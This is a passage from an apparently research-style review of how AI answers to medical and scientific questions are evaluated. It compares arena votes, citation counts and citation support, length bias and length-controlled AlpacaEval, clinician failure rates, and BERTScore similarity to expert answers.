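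This is strong evidence against assuming that a detailed form gives better results, but it is not conclusive for medical and scientific answers. The rubrics listed specific points for each task, while Hwang and colleagues ask about broad qualities such as coverage. The intended order also came from the prompts. If the prompts mostly changed things that a lawyer notices at a glance but that are missing from the rubric, the test was bound to favour choices over rubric scores. A sensible compromise might be to ask experts which of two answers is more accurate, and then which is more complete. This would keep the ease of comparing answers and record the reasons for each choice.

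### Safety in medicine needs its own measure

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) that the choice of measure is itself a safety issue in medicine. Their group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, runs a platform where clinicians both vote on answers and rate them on separate criteria. They point out that a vote compresses several criteria into one forced choice, so an answer can win because it is clear, confident and well organised, even if it is less accurate or less safe than the other.

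Collecting more votes does not fix this. It narrows the margin of error around each system's strength, but the strength still reflects what voters liked, so the ranking is no better a guide to safety. Having clinicians vote does not seem to be enough either, since the model they preferred most in this dataset still received failing ratings for harmlessness 18% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues warn that training models on such votes may make them more persuasive without making them more reliable.

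Separate ratings solve only part of the problem, because averages can hide dangerous answers. The EPFL platform rates answers from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) to +2 (strong). If two systems each answer 100 questions, one could score +1 on every answer while the other scores +2 on 75 and −2 on 25. Both would average +1, but a quarter of the second system's answers would be dangerous or materially misleading.

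Elhassan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report failure rates, meaning the share of ratings at −1 or below. On their scale, −1 already means that an answer could mislead or omits something important. They want separate rates for harmlessness and accuracy, broken down by medical specialty, because a system can do well overall and still be unsafe in one field.

The study of hospital patients' questions shows how easily a ranking can hide errors. Soni and Demner-Fushman scored each answer's use of general medical knowledge by adding a point for each student who found the knowledge appropriate and subtracting one for each who found it incorrect or contradictory. An answer that used no general knowledge got zero. One incorrect answer and one good one therefore have the same total as two answers that add no medical knowledge. Students marked knowledge as incorrect or contradictory in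 only 3.8% of judgments, so even a perfect match with their ranking would be fairly weak evidence of which systems make dangerous errors.

This view can still take votes into account. Elhassan and colleagues also produced an adjusted ranking that reversed a clinician's vote if that clinician had rated the losing answer as safer or more accurate. The main weakness of their approach is that a harm rating is a clinician's opinion of a text, not a record of what happened to a patient. The failure rate also depends on how difficult the questions were.

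### Where the views part

The four views lead to different expectations on seven points, most of which researchers can test:

- Whether readers want more citations or better ones. Miroyan and colleagues found that public voters favoured extra citations even when these were irrelevant to the claim, while Zhao and colleagues found that researchers penalised citations that did not support it.
- Whether readers prefer longer answers for their length or for what the extra text contains.
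- Whether similarity to an expert's answer shows quality, as much of the case for cheap scores assumes.
- Whether a language model or a checklist can judge in the reader's place without knowing why the reader asked.
- Whether a measure that ranks systems well can also judge single answers, and which people should serve as the judges.
- Whether patients are satisfied with the answers that serve them well.
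- Whether clinicians, who have the best chance of spotting a dangerous answer, prefer the safer one.

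## Whether readers want more citations or better ones

Members of the public seem to slightly prefer answers with more citations, but researchers may not. A citation count takes almost no effort to compute, so it would be a very convenient score if readers reliably had this preference.

### Different results from two arenas

Search Arena's coefficient of 0.209 for citation count, or a win rate of about 55%, is based on the number of citations, regardless of what the cited pages contain. Miroyan and colleagues also examined about 800 conversations to see whether the content mattered. They used a language model to split each answer into claims and label the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They then included the number of citations with each label in the Bradley–Terry model.

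The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, each corresponding to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them.

In SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller coefficient for citation count, 0.039, or a win rate of about 51%. They also had a language model check the citations, but they put irrelevant and contradicting ones in a single category. Answers with more supporting citations had a win rate of about 54% (coefficient 0.155), compared with about 46% for answers with more irrelevant or contradicting ones (coefficient −0.154).

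The obvious explanation is that different people voted. SciArena's voters were researchers who could look at the cited papers, and some may have recognised a miscited paper without opening it. Search Arena's public voters had little reason to follow links.

The public could value supporting citations noticeably more than irrelevant ones even though the coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27, are nearly equal, because with 800 votes such coefficients have a margin of error of at least 0.14 either way. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected citations labeled "irrelevant", they also found some loosely related sources and some inferences that departed subtly from the cited page, which a voter who opened the link might well have accepted. Finally, answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for answers with more in them. Still,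 these problems seem unlikely to turn a negative effect like SciArena's into +0.27, so the difference between the arenas is probably real.

### What a citation count picks up

The arenas also differ in where the citations come from. Each system in Search Arena runs its own web search, so an answer with more citations may come from a system that found more useful material. Voters could prefer that answer for its content without looking at the links.

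There is some evidence that a higher citation count can be a sign of a better search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could read a large amount of web content and 57.6% with a medium amount, and systems with the larger setting also cite more sources. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, however, the setting made no significant difference. In SciArena, both models receive the same passages, so a higher count can't reflect a better search. That alone could explain much of the drop from 0.209 to 0.039.

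Length is a less likely explanation. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 Search Arena votes, Arena found a coefficient of 0.234 for citation count. The effect remained significant after controls for length and for the types of source cited, but none of these controls measured how good the retrieved material was.

Even in Search Arena, citation count would be a poor way to rank systems. In Arena's earlier analysis, Sonar Pro with the large setting cited two to three times as many sources as Google's Gemini models but ranked well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning and generally won more often. Miroyan and colleagues observed these models filtering out irrelevant pages, which would lower the count and improve the answer.

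The type of source matters too, though not much. Holding citation count constant, Miroyan and colleagues found small positive coefficients for technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and a negative one for Wikipedia (−0.071). Each of these moves the win rate by less than two percentage points. After reading some of the losing answers, they suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too static for questions about current events. If so, the negative coefficient reflects a poor fit with the question more than distrust of Wikipedia.

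Researchers may have the opposite preference. When Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to compare SciArena with commercial tools, the researchers complained that ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes cited blogs and media articles, which they considered less trustworthy than papers. Four people are too few to establish much, but a score that rewards the sources the public votes for could easily penalise the sources a doctor would want a patient to read.

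### Separating count from diversity

Hou and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of the 12,283 SciArena votes with a clear winner, so their results must differ from those of Zhao and colleagues mostly because of the statistical model.

Hou and colleagues measured citation diversity by the Shannon entropy of the sources in an answer:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of different sources and *p_i* is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. Diversity is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and low when it keeps returning to a few. Some invented answers show how it differs from a count:

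| Sources cited | Citation count | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four papers, once each | 4 | 2.00 |
| The same four papers, twice each | 8 | 2.00 |
| Eight papers, once each | 8 | 3.00 |
| One paper seven times, another once | 8 | 0.54 |

The mixed-effects model also included the average age of the cited papers and each answer's length and unique content. To measure unique content, Hou and colleagues removed the citations and used BERTScore to estimate how much of one answer the other also covered. They expressed every feature as the difference between the two answers, in standard deviations, and every result as a change in the chance of winning.

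An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). An answer with one standard deviation more diversity was 1.8 points more likely to win, but this effect is only just distinguishable from zero (0.1 to 3.5). Unique content had the largest effect, at 4.2 points. Neither the age of the papers nor the length of the answer made a significant difference.

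Because the model holds diversity constant, the negative citation coefficient describes something like the step from the first row of the table to the second, where the answer cites the same papers more often. The repeated citations give the reader nothing new to follow up, and they clutter the text because SciArena prints authors' names and years in the middle of sentences. The negative figure therefore does not mean that researchers dislike well-referenced answers.

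Moving from the first row to the third adds citations to new papers, which raises both count and diversity. If each rose by one standard deviation, the answer's chance of winning would still fall by about 1.8 points, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

### How the sign can change

In a regression without diversity and unique content, the citation coefficient includes part of their effects. For small effects, it is approximately

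$$b_{\text{count only}} \approx b_{\text{count}} + r_D\, b_{\text{diversity}} + r_U\, b_{\text{unique}}$$

where *r_D* and *r_U* are the correlations of citation count with diversity and with unique content.

Leaving out diversity would not by itself reverse the sign of these estimates. Even if citation count and diversity were perfectly correlated, the coefficient would be −3.5 + 1.8, or about −1.8 using unrounded figures. Unique content could account for the rest. If citation count had a correlation of 0.6 with both features, the coefficient would be very close to zero, not far from the one-point advantage Zhao and colleagues found. The 0.6 is hypothetical, but it shows that both results can be right. Answers with more citations may do slightly better overall because they tend to say more and draw on more sources, while among answers equal in those respects, the one with more citations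 does worse.

A developer using citation counts to predict which of two existing answers a researcher will prefer can rely on the simpler regression, because the other features that usually accompany more citations will also be present. For a developer deciding whether to add citations to a finished answer, the result from Hou and colleagues is more relevant, because the text would stay the same. However, Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so some of the 3.5 points may reflect the penalty for bad citations that Zhao and colleagues found.

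The effect also varies with the readers and their questions. Hou and colleagues' final model adjusted the citation effect separately for each academic subject, so the average of −3.5 points may not apply to medicine.

Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 pairs from ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions drawn from survey articles, with votes from PhD-level annotators. The effects were in the same direction but larger. Answers with one standard deviation more citations had a 6.5-point lower chance of winning, and those with one standard deviation more diversity had an 11.7-point higher chance. In some answers, the reference numbers in the text did not match the list at the end. One standard deviation more of these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning, so the annotators seem to have noticed sloppy referencing.

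The agreement between the two datasets is encouraging, but the ResearchQA estimates are weak. The interval for citation count ran from −12.9 to almost zero. All the answers came from the same two models, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If annotators generally preferred one model for its clarity, for example, and that model also cited more varied sources, some of that preference would appear as an effect of citation diversity.

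### Requests for a literature review

Researchers sometimes prefer answers with more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a similarly named but separate arena where PhD students and faculty members vote on the output of AI research systems. On requests for literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently did better, even if they discussed each source only briefly. They often beat answers that cited fewer but more important works and explained them well. When the gap in citations was large, it had "an almost decisive effect", as in one example where one answer had only five.

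The analysis gives examples but no coefficients, and it doesn't control for length or content, so it can't show how large the effect is. It may not conflict with the SciArena results. Someone who asks for a literature review wants sources, and five are too few whatever their quality. In SciArena, only about 4% of questions asked for papers, while 35% asked for an explanation of a concept. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together also wants an explanation, or just a yes or no. I expect citation count to matter less to that patient than to a researcher starting a review.

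### Experiments that change only the citations

Two experiments kept the text of the answer fixed, which avoids the problem of correlated features. Both measured trust rather than preference or satisfaction.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to the top Google results for the answer's text, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

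Readers trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and trusted random links less than relevant ones. But they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. If this holds more widely, readers respond to whether an answer has sources at all, and citations beyond the first add little.

The number of participants limits the strength of this evidence. The test that compared zero, one and five citations overstates the certainty of the differences it found, because it treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them. Five sources are also of little use in a three-sentence answer, whereas answers in Search Arena were much longer and typically had about six. Finally, Ding and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time, and a difference between one link and five is easier to notice when the answers are side by side.

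*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI-generated search results for nine set questions, mostly about public policy, and rated the results' accuracy, believability and completeness, among other qualities. Adding references raised trust, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented.

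This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that random links lowered trust, but the two studies probably tested different kinds of bad link. A link taken from someone else's question is often visibly off topic, while an invented reference can look right until someone opens it. Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as checking.

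Only one of Li and Aral's nine questions, how often adults need vaccines, was one a patient might ask. References did not significantly raise trust in that answer, or in the answer about universal healthcare. But the effect was also not significant for four of the other seven questions, and each question alone provides much less data than all nine together. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are more careful about health.

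### How often medical citations hold up

If readers rarely check links, it matters a lot how often the links are good. Audits of AI search engines go back at least to Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). For medicine, the main evidence comes from SourceCheckup, a system that uses language models to split an answer into statements and check them against the cited pages.

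An early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reported these results:

| Model | Links that work | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web retrieval | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Retrieval nearly eliminated dead links, but almost a third of statements still had no support from any source in the answer. For GPT-4 with retrieval, 69% of statements had support and 54% of answers were fully supported (last two columns). If all of its answers contained the same number of statements, only about a third of the statements in the remaining answers would have support. That share would be higher if the fully supported answers were shorter. Either way, the unsupported statements seem to cluster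 in particular answers, so the 69% average gives a patient little idea of how far to trust a particular answer.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Roughly 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, about the same as for the earlier GPT-4 with retrieval. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the automated results.

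A later audit outside medicine found a similar range. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports that a team led by Salesforce researchers tested public AI search tools on 303 queries and found that between a quarter and nearly half of claims were unsupported. The figure was 97.5% for one tool that writes long research reports. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the SourceCheckup studies, and they probably cite better, but these figures don't measure the improvement.

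### Counting citations and checking them

An answer's citation count can rise while its citation precision falls. Suppose an answer makes ten statements and cites a good source for six of them. All six citations support their statements, so citation precision is 100%. Six of the ten statements have support, so citation recall is 60%. If the developer adds an irrelevant link to each of the other four statements, the count rises to ten, precision falls to 60%, and recall stays the same. Based on the Search Arena results, public voters might like the answer slightly better with the added links.

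Checking citations takes more work than counting them, because software has to fetch every page and a model has to read it. It seems to work reasonably well in medicine. *MedCite* (2025), which introduces a method for adding citations to medical answers, reports that its automatic evaluation correlated well with experts' annotations.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A page on back pain might fully support a sentence about the usual dose of ibuprofen and still be the wrong page for someone on a blood thinner. SourceCheckup tests for existence and support, but judging adequacy requires knowing something about the patient.

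Citation support is worth measuring in medicine whether or not it predicts satisfaction, because it makes an answer easier to verify for the few people who try. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that an invented reference can mislead those same people. The only reason to use citation count is that readers may prefer more citations, and the evidence for that preference is a modest correlation among public voters that shrinks or reverses among researchers.

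### Testing the effect of count alone

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the number of citations itself affects readers' votes. Many answers cite several good sources for the same claim. An arena could randomly show voters either all of those sources or just one per claim, without changing the text. Every claim would still be supported, so any difference in votes would be due to the number of citations. Search Arena has already randomised citation format for live voters, so randomising the number should be technically easy.

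A test would need about 3,100 votes, split between the two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in win rate from 50% to 55%. Search Arena collected four times as many in about seven weeks. Detecting a one-percentage-point effect like SciArena's would take nearly 80,000 votes, but an effect that small would hardly matter for choosing a score.

Two additions would make the results more useful. Replacing some of the extra sources with irrelevant ones would show whether readers prefer answers that are well supported or only answers that look well supported. Asking some people to rate a single answer to their own question would measure satisfaction directly and show whether the effect depends on comparing two answers.

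For medical questions, the most important version of this experiment would add good citations to the correct parts of an answer that also contains a dangerous error. Researchers could run it safely by having volunteers respond to a fictional patient's question and then telling them the right answer. If the citations made volunteers more likely to accept the error, developers who reward answers for the number of citations, or even for how well the citations support the claims, could be making wrong answers more convincing.

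## Whether readers prefer longer answers for their length

Readers tend to pick the longer of two answers to the same question. They may be mistaking length for thoroughness, in which case they would reward padding as much as useful content. Or they may want the content that makes an answer longer, such as warnings and explanations. A good score has to correct for length if readers like it for its own sake, but the same correction would penalise useful answers if readers want the extra content.

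### Picking the longer answer

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics against specialists' choices between long answers. None reliably matched those choices, and picking the longer answer did about as well as the metrics.

The specialists' explanations suggest they cared about what the extra words contained. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the 50 explanations that Xu and colleagues analysed. On history questions, specialists preferred the human-written answers about three times in four, and these averaged 356 words, far longer than the AI model's. In 50 explanations from crowdworkers on an earlier project, completeness was decisive in only six, and conciseness mattered more often than it did for the specialists. The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, but it is a reason to doubt that lay readers always want more text.

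### Length in the arenas

Arena voters do favour longer answers, by amounts that differ between arenas. The win rates below are for an answer that is longer by one standard unit, when both systems are equally strong:

| Votes | Length coefficient | Win rate of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
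| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

Training can enlarge these small advantages. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on people's preferences greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers.

The coefficient for factual lookups is some of the better evidence that readers want content. Someone who asks for a date or a dose needs little text, and Miroyan and colleagues found that answers to such questions averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. A preference for length itself should show up on every kind of question, yet the coefficient for factual lookups is less than half the overall one. With roughly 2,400 votes on factual questions, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. But the coefficient is still positive, so some of the preference remains even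 where extra text should be least useful.

Zhao and colleagues interpret SciArena's low coefficient as a sign that researchers are less biased towards length. That may be right, but the coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation of length within each arena. SciArena gives both models the same passages and instructions, which may make their answers more similar in length. If so, one standard deviation is a smaller difference in length there, and researchers could value each extra word as much as other voters do. Researchers don't object to detail. When Zhao and colleagues examined 100 votes in which both answers were poor or a top model lost, "lack of detail" was one of the five common faults.

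Formatting seems to matter much less than length on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control, reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length but only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for whatever comes with length.

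### Accounting for content and formatting

The length effect in SciArena disappears in the reanalysis by Hou and colleagues, which holds unique content constant. An answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Unique content did make an answer more likely to win. This fits the view that researchers want additional material and don't care how many words it takes.

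The analysis is limited because its measure of unique content counts any text that the other answer doesn't match, including irrelevant text. The model also treats each extra unit of length as having the same effect. Hou and colleagues note that readers may prefer longer answers only up to a point. If preference rises with length and then falls, a straight line fitted to the data can be flat even though length matters.

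The result was very different in their second dataset, ResearchQA, where an answer longer by one standard deviation was 21.4 points more likely to win and unique content had no significant effect. An effect that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 169 comparisons. However, all the answers came from two models, and the regression did not account for which model wrote each answer. If annotators preferred the wordier model for its accuracy or clarity, that preference would show up as an effect of length. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators and in how the votes were collected may also have contributed. SciArena deserves much more weight because it covers far more models and votes.

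In MedArena, where the voters are clinicians, the measured effect of length depends on the method of analysis. The median preferred answer was about 15% longer than the median rejected one, a highly significant difference. But when Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and the strength of each system in a Bradley–Terry model, the coefficient for length was close to zero. Bold text and lists still had significant effects, but headers and the presence of citations did not.

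Wu and colleagues' result only weakly supports their conclusion that length contributes little to how clinicians perceive quality. With 1,571 votes, the margin of error on the length coefficient is at least 0.10, and the overlap between length and formatting widens it, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as SciArena's. The model also attributes the effect of anything a system does consistently, including writing long answers, to that system's overall strength.

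The effect of bold text and lists is plausible if many clinicians only skimmed the answers, since formatting makes the main points easier to find. SciArena removes formatting before the vote, so it can't show whether formatting affects researchers in the same way.

Clinicians cited depth and detail in about a third of the 153 comments explaining their choices, and accuracy in about a fifth. Controlling for style changed the ranking only slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first.

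### How length control can remove quality

Suppose two systems answer 200 questions about medicines. On 100 of them, their answers make the same points at the same length, and each system wins half the votes. On the other 100, system A adds a warning that system B leaves out. This makes A's answers 40 words longer, and A wins 80 of the 100 votes. Overall, A wins 130 of the 200 votes, or 65%.

In a regression on these votes, the systems are equal when their answers are equally long, and A wins only when its answer is longer. The regression therefore attributes all of A's advantage to length. The length-controlled win rate is 50%, and A gets no credit for the warning.

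Now suppose that the extra 40 words are padding and that padding impresses readers. The votes and the corrected win rate could be exactly the same, but this time the correction would be right. Lengths and votes alone can't distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires either a measure of content, as Hou and colleagues used, or an experiment.

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that Bu and colleagues tested in 2025 to make reward models less sensitive to length. One balanced the training data by length, and the other had the model estimate length separately from quality. Both weakened the link between reward and length but made the models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On questions where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

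### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and its successors

The standard correction for length came from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the system's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the system's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system could easily raise its win rate through a change of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

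Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The first step is to fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns the sum in brackets into a probability. The *θ* terms are the general strengths of the system *m* and the baseline *b*. *L* is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and *φ* is the effect of length for this system. The tanh function levels off, so the first 500 extra words matter more than the next 500. The last term allows for the difficulty *γ* of each instruction *x*, which may affect the two systems differently.

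The second step sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and averages the results. After this correction, the same change in prompts moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Systems that gave shorter answers gained, and one version of GPT-4 rose 20 places.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with the rank correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98, although an increase of this size is only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena voters also favour longer answers, so the increase does not show that people are indifferent to length. More likely, the judge favoured length more strongly than the voters did, and removing its preference entirely brought the ranking closer to theirs.

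The correction can itself be gamed by exploiting the ambiguity in the example above. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how large *φ* can become reduced this to 12.2%. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the method only on fairly simple English instructions and that it assumes answers should be compared at equal length. That assumption is debatable for a question about drug interactions, because a shorter answer may omit a warning that matters to the patient.

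Newer leaderboards apply the same idea to people's votes and correct for more features. Style control added formatting, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. These corrections still can't separate padding from useful detail.

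*One Bias After Another* (2026) takes a more promising approach by holding correctness fixed. It gives reward models three answers to each maths question: a short correct one, a long correct one and an incorrect one. A model should not score the incorrect answer above a correct one merely because their lengths differ. One older reward model gave long answers higher scores, but some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalised them. The same test could work for settled medical questions, for example by comparing the doctor's advice on ibuprofen, written at two lengths, with a wrong answer. It would be harder to construct because a medical answer can be correct and still leave out something the patient needs.

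### Experiments that change the length

In JudgmentBench, the legal study, lawyers' choices matched the intended order of quality better than their rubric scores did, but the better answers were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs.

They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. The lawyers had chosen the better answer 67% of the time, so length would account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance. The estimate also implies that lawyers chose the weaker answer slightly more often than the better one when the weaker one was longer. It assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it.

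This is a large effect for experienced professionals, and it weakens the case for relying on their overall choices. But it does not prove bias, as Yang and colleagues stress. The experiment changed length without holding content fixed, and a longer version of a weak legal memo probably covers more issues, which a lawyer may reasonably want.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. Again, an answer that is too short has less content as well as fewer words. In medicine, this preference would be dangerous whatever its cause, because the shorter answer can be the safe one, as in the ibuprofen example.

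### What patients want from longer answers

Experiments that give patients the same medical advice at two lengths are hard to find. The available studies mostly ask patients how much information they want, and patients usually say they want more. In *A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer*, a randomised trial with 142 patients, 62% would have liked more information and only 4% less. This was true whether the answers came from a chatbot or from physicians. Yet 81% said they were satisfied with the amount they got, so patients who want more information are not necessarily dissatisfied.

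Patients waiting for a scan gave similar reasons for preferring ChatGPT to hospital websites. According to *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, some found the websites superficial and praised ChatGPT's more detailed explanations. But clarity was the most common theme in the patients' comments, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the websites in much more than length.

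Beyond some length, more text may stop helping. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, with AI replies, which averaged 1,471. Longer clinician replies received higher satisfaction ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), but the association was weaker and not significant for AI replies (0.10). The AI replies also varied more in length, so if ratings were about equally spread out in both groups, each extra character was associated with more than four times as much extra satisfaction in clinicians' replies as in AI replies. This pattern would be expected if patients want content, since a reply of two or three sentences often leaves something out and one of 250 words has usually covered the main points. However, the lengths were not assigned at random.

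A much larger study comes closer to separating the effect of length from that of information. *Association Between Physician Communication Features and Patient Outcomes in Telemedicine* analysed 304,337 online visits at a Beijing hospital. Each additional text message from the physician was associated with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in patient loyalty, with the total amount of information held fixed statistically. This may not reflect a preference for length itself, because the study counted messages rather than words, and a physician who sends several messages may seem more attentive. A chatbot that pads a single answer would not necessarily get the same benefit.

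There is even less evidence on whether patients understand long answers. In *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery*, most patients said they appreciated the extra detail in ChatGPT's answers, and none reported being unable to understand the answer. Some had trouble with particular terms, and half said they would still look for more information. But these patients were judging their own understanding, and a patient who has misunderstood a dose may still find the answer clear. A proper test would ask patients to explain what they would do next.

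Longer answers also give a model more opportunities to be wrong. On the EPFL platform, where clinicians likewise tended to prefer the longer answer, Elhassan and colleagues found that long answers were rated as failing on accuracy 49.6% of the time and short ones 24.1%. For harmlessness, the rates were 49.7% and 22.6%. Part of the gap probably reflects harder cases, since answers to long case descriptions also failed more often than answers to short ones. But length alone could produce a gap this large. If errors were equally common per word and one error were enough to fail, an answer two and a half times as long would fail about 50% of the time instead of 24%.

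Clinicians' votes also seem to be a weaker guide to accuracy when answers are long. Among short answers, clinicians tended to prefer the more accurate models (a rank correlation of 0.62), but among long answers their preferences were unrelated to accuracy (0.01). About a dozen models are too few to be confident in that difference, but it is what one would expect if clinicians check short answers and skim long ones.

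## Whether similarity to an expert's answer shows quality

Comparing an answer with an expert's has an advantage over counting words or citations, because the expert has decided what a good answer should contain. But two answers can use nearly the same words and give opposite advice, or use different words and both be right.

### How BERTScore compares two texts

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to fix a weakness of word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference but shares only one word with it.

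BERTScore splits the answer and the reference into tokens. A language model, originally BERT, turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, so "cold" has different vectors in "a cold drink" and "a bad cold". The software calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the answer and every token in the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

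The next step is greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if another token already has the same partner. The average over the reference's tokens is recall, which reflects how much of the reference the answer covers. The average over the answer's tokens is precision, which reflects how much of the answer has a counterpart in the reference. F1 combines the two:

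$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *x* is the reference, *y* is the answer, and |*x*| and |*y*| are their lengths in tokens.

Suppose the reference is "take paracetamol instead" and the answer is "use paracetamol". The similarities in this table are invented:

| Reference token | "use" | "paracetamol" |
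|---|---|---|
| "take" | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "paracetamol" | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| "instead" | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The best matches for the three reference tokens score 0.80, 0.95 and 0.50, which average to a recall of 0.75. The best matches for the two answer tokens score 0.80 and 0.95, which average to a precision of about 0.88. F1 is 0.81. The word "instead" has no close match in the answer, which lowers recall but not precision.

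Scores can in theory range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores fall in a much narrower range, so a raw score of 0.84 can be unimpressive. To make scores easier to read, they calculated the average score of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled so that this average became zero. Rescaling doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

In tests on machine translation and image captions, BERTScore generally matched people's judgments better than older scores did. But two good answers to a medical question can differ much more in content and length than two good translations of the same text.

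### A reversed instruction

Suppose the reference is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" (a common blood thinner) and the answer is "take ibuprofen with warfarin". All four words of the answer also appear in the reference. If each matches its counterpart at 0.95, a little below 1 because the surrounding text differs, and the best matches for "do" and "not" are 0.60 and 0.50, then precision is 0.95, recall is 0.82 and F1 is 0.88. A safe answer in different words, such as "avoid combining these two medicines", would score only 0.70 if its best matches averaged 0.70 in both directions.

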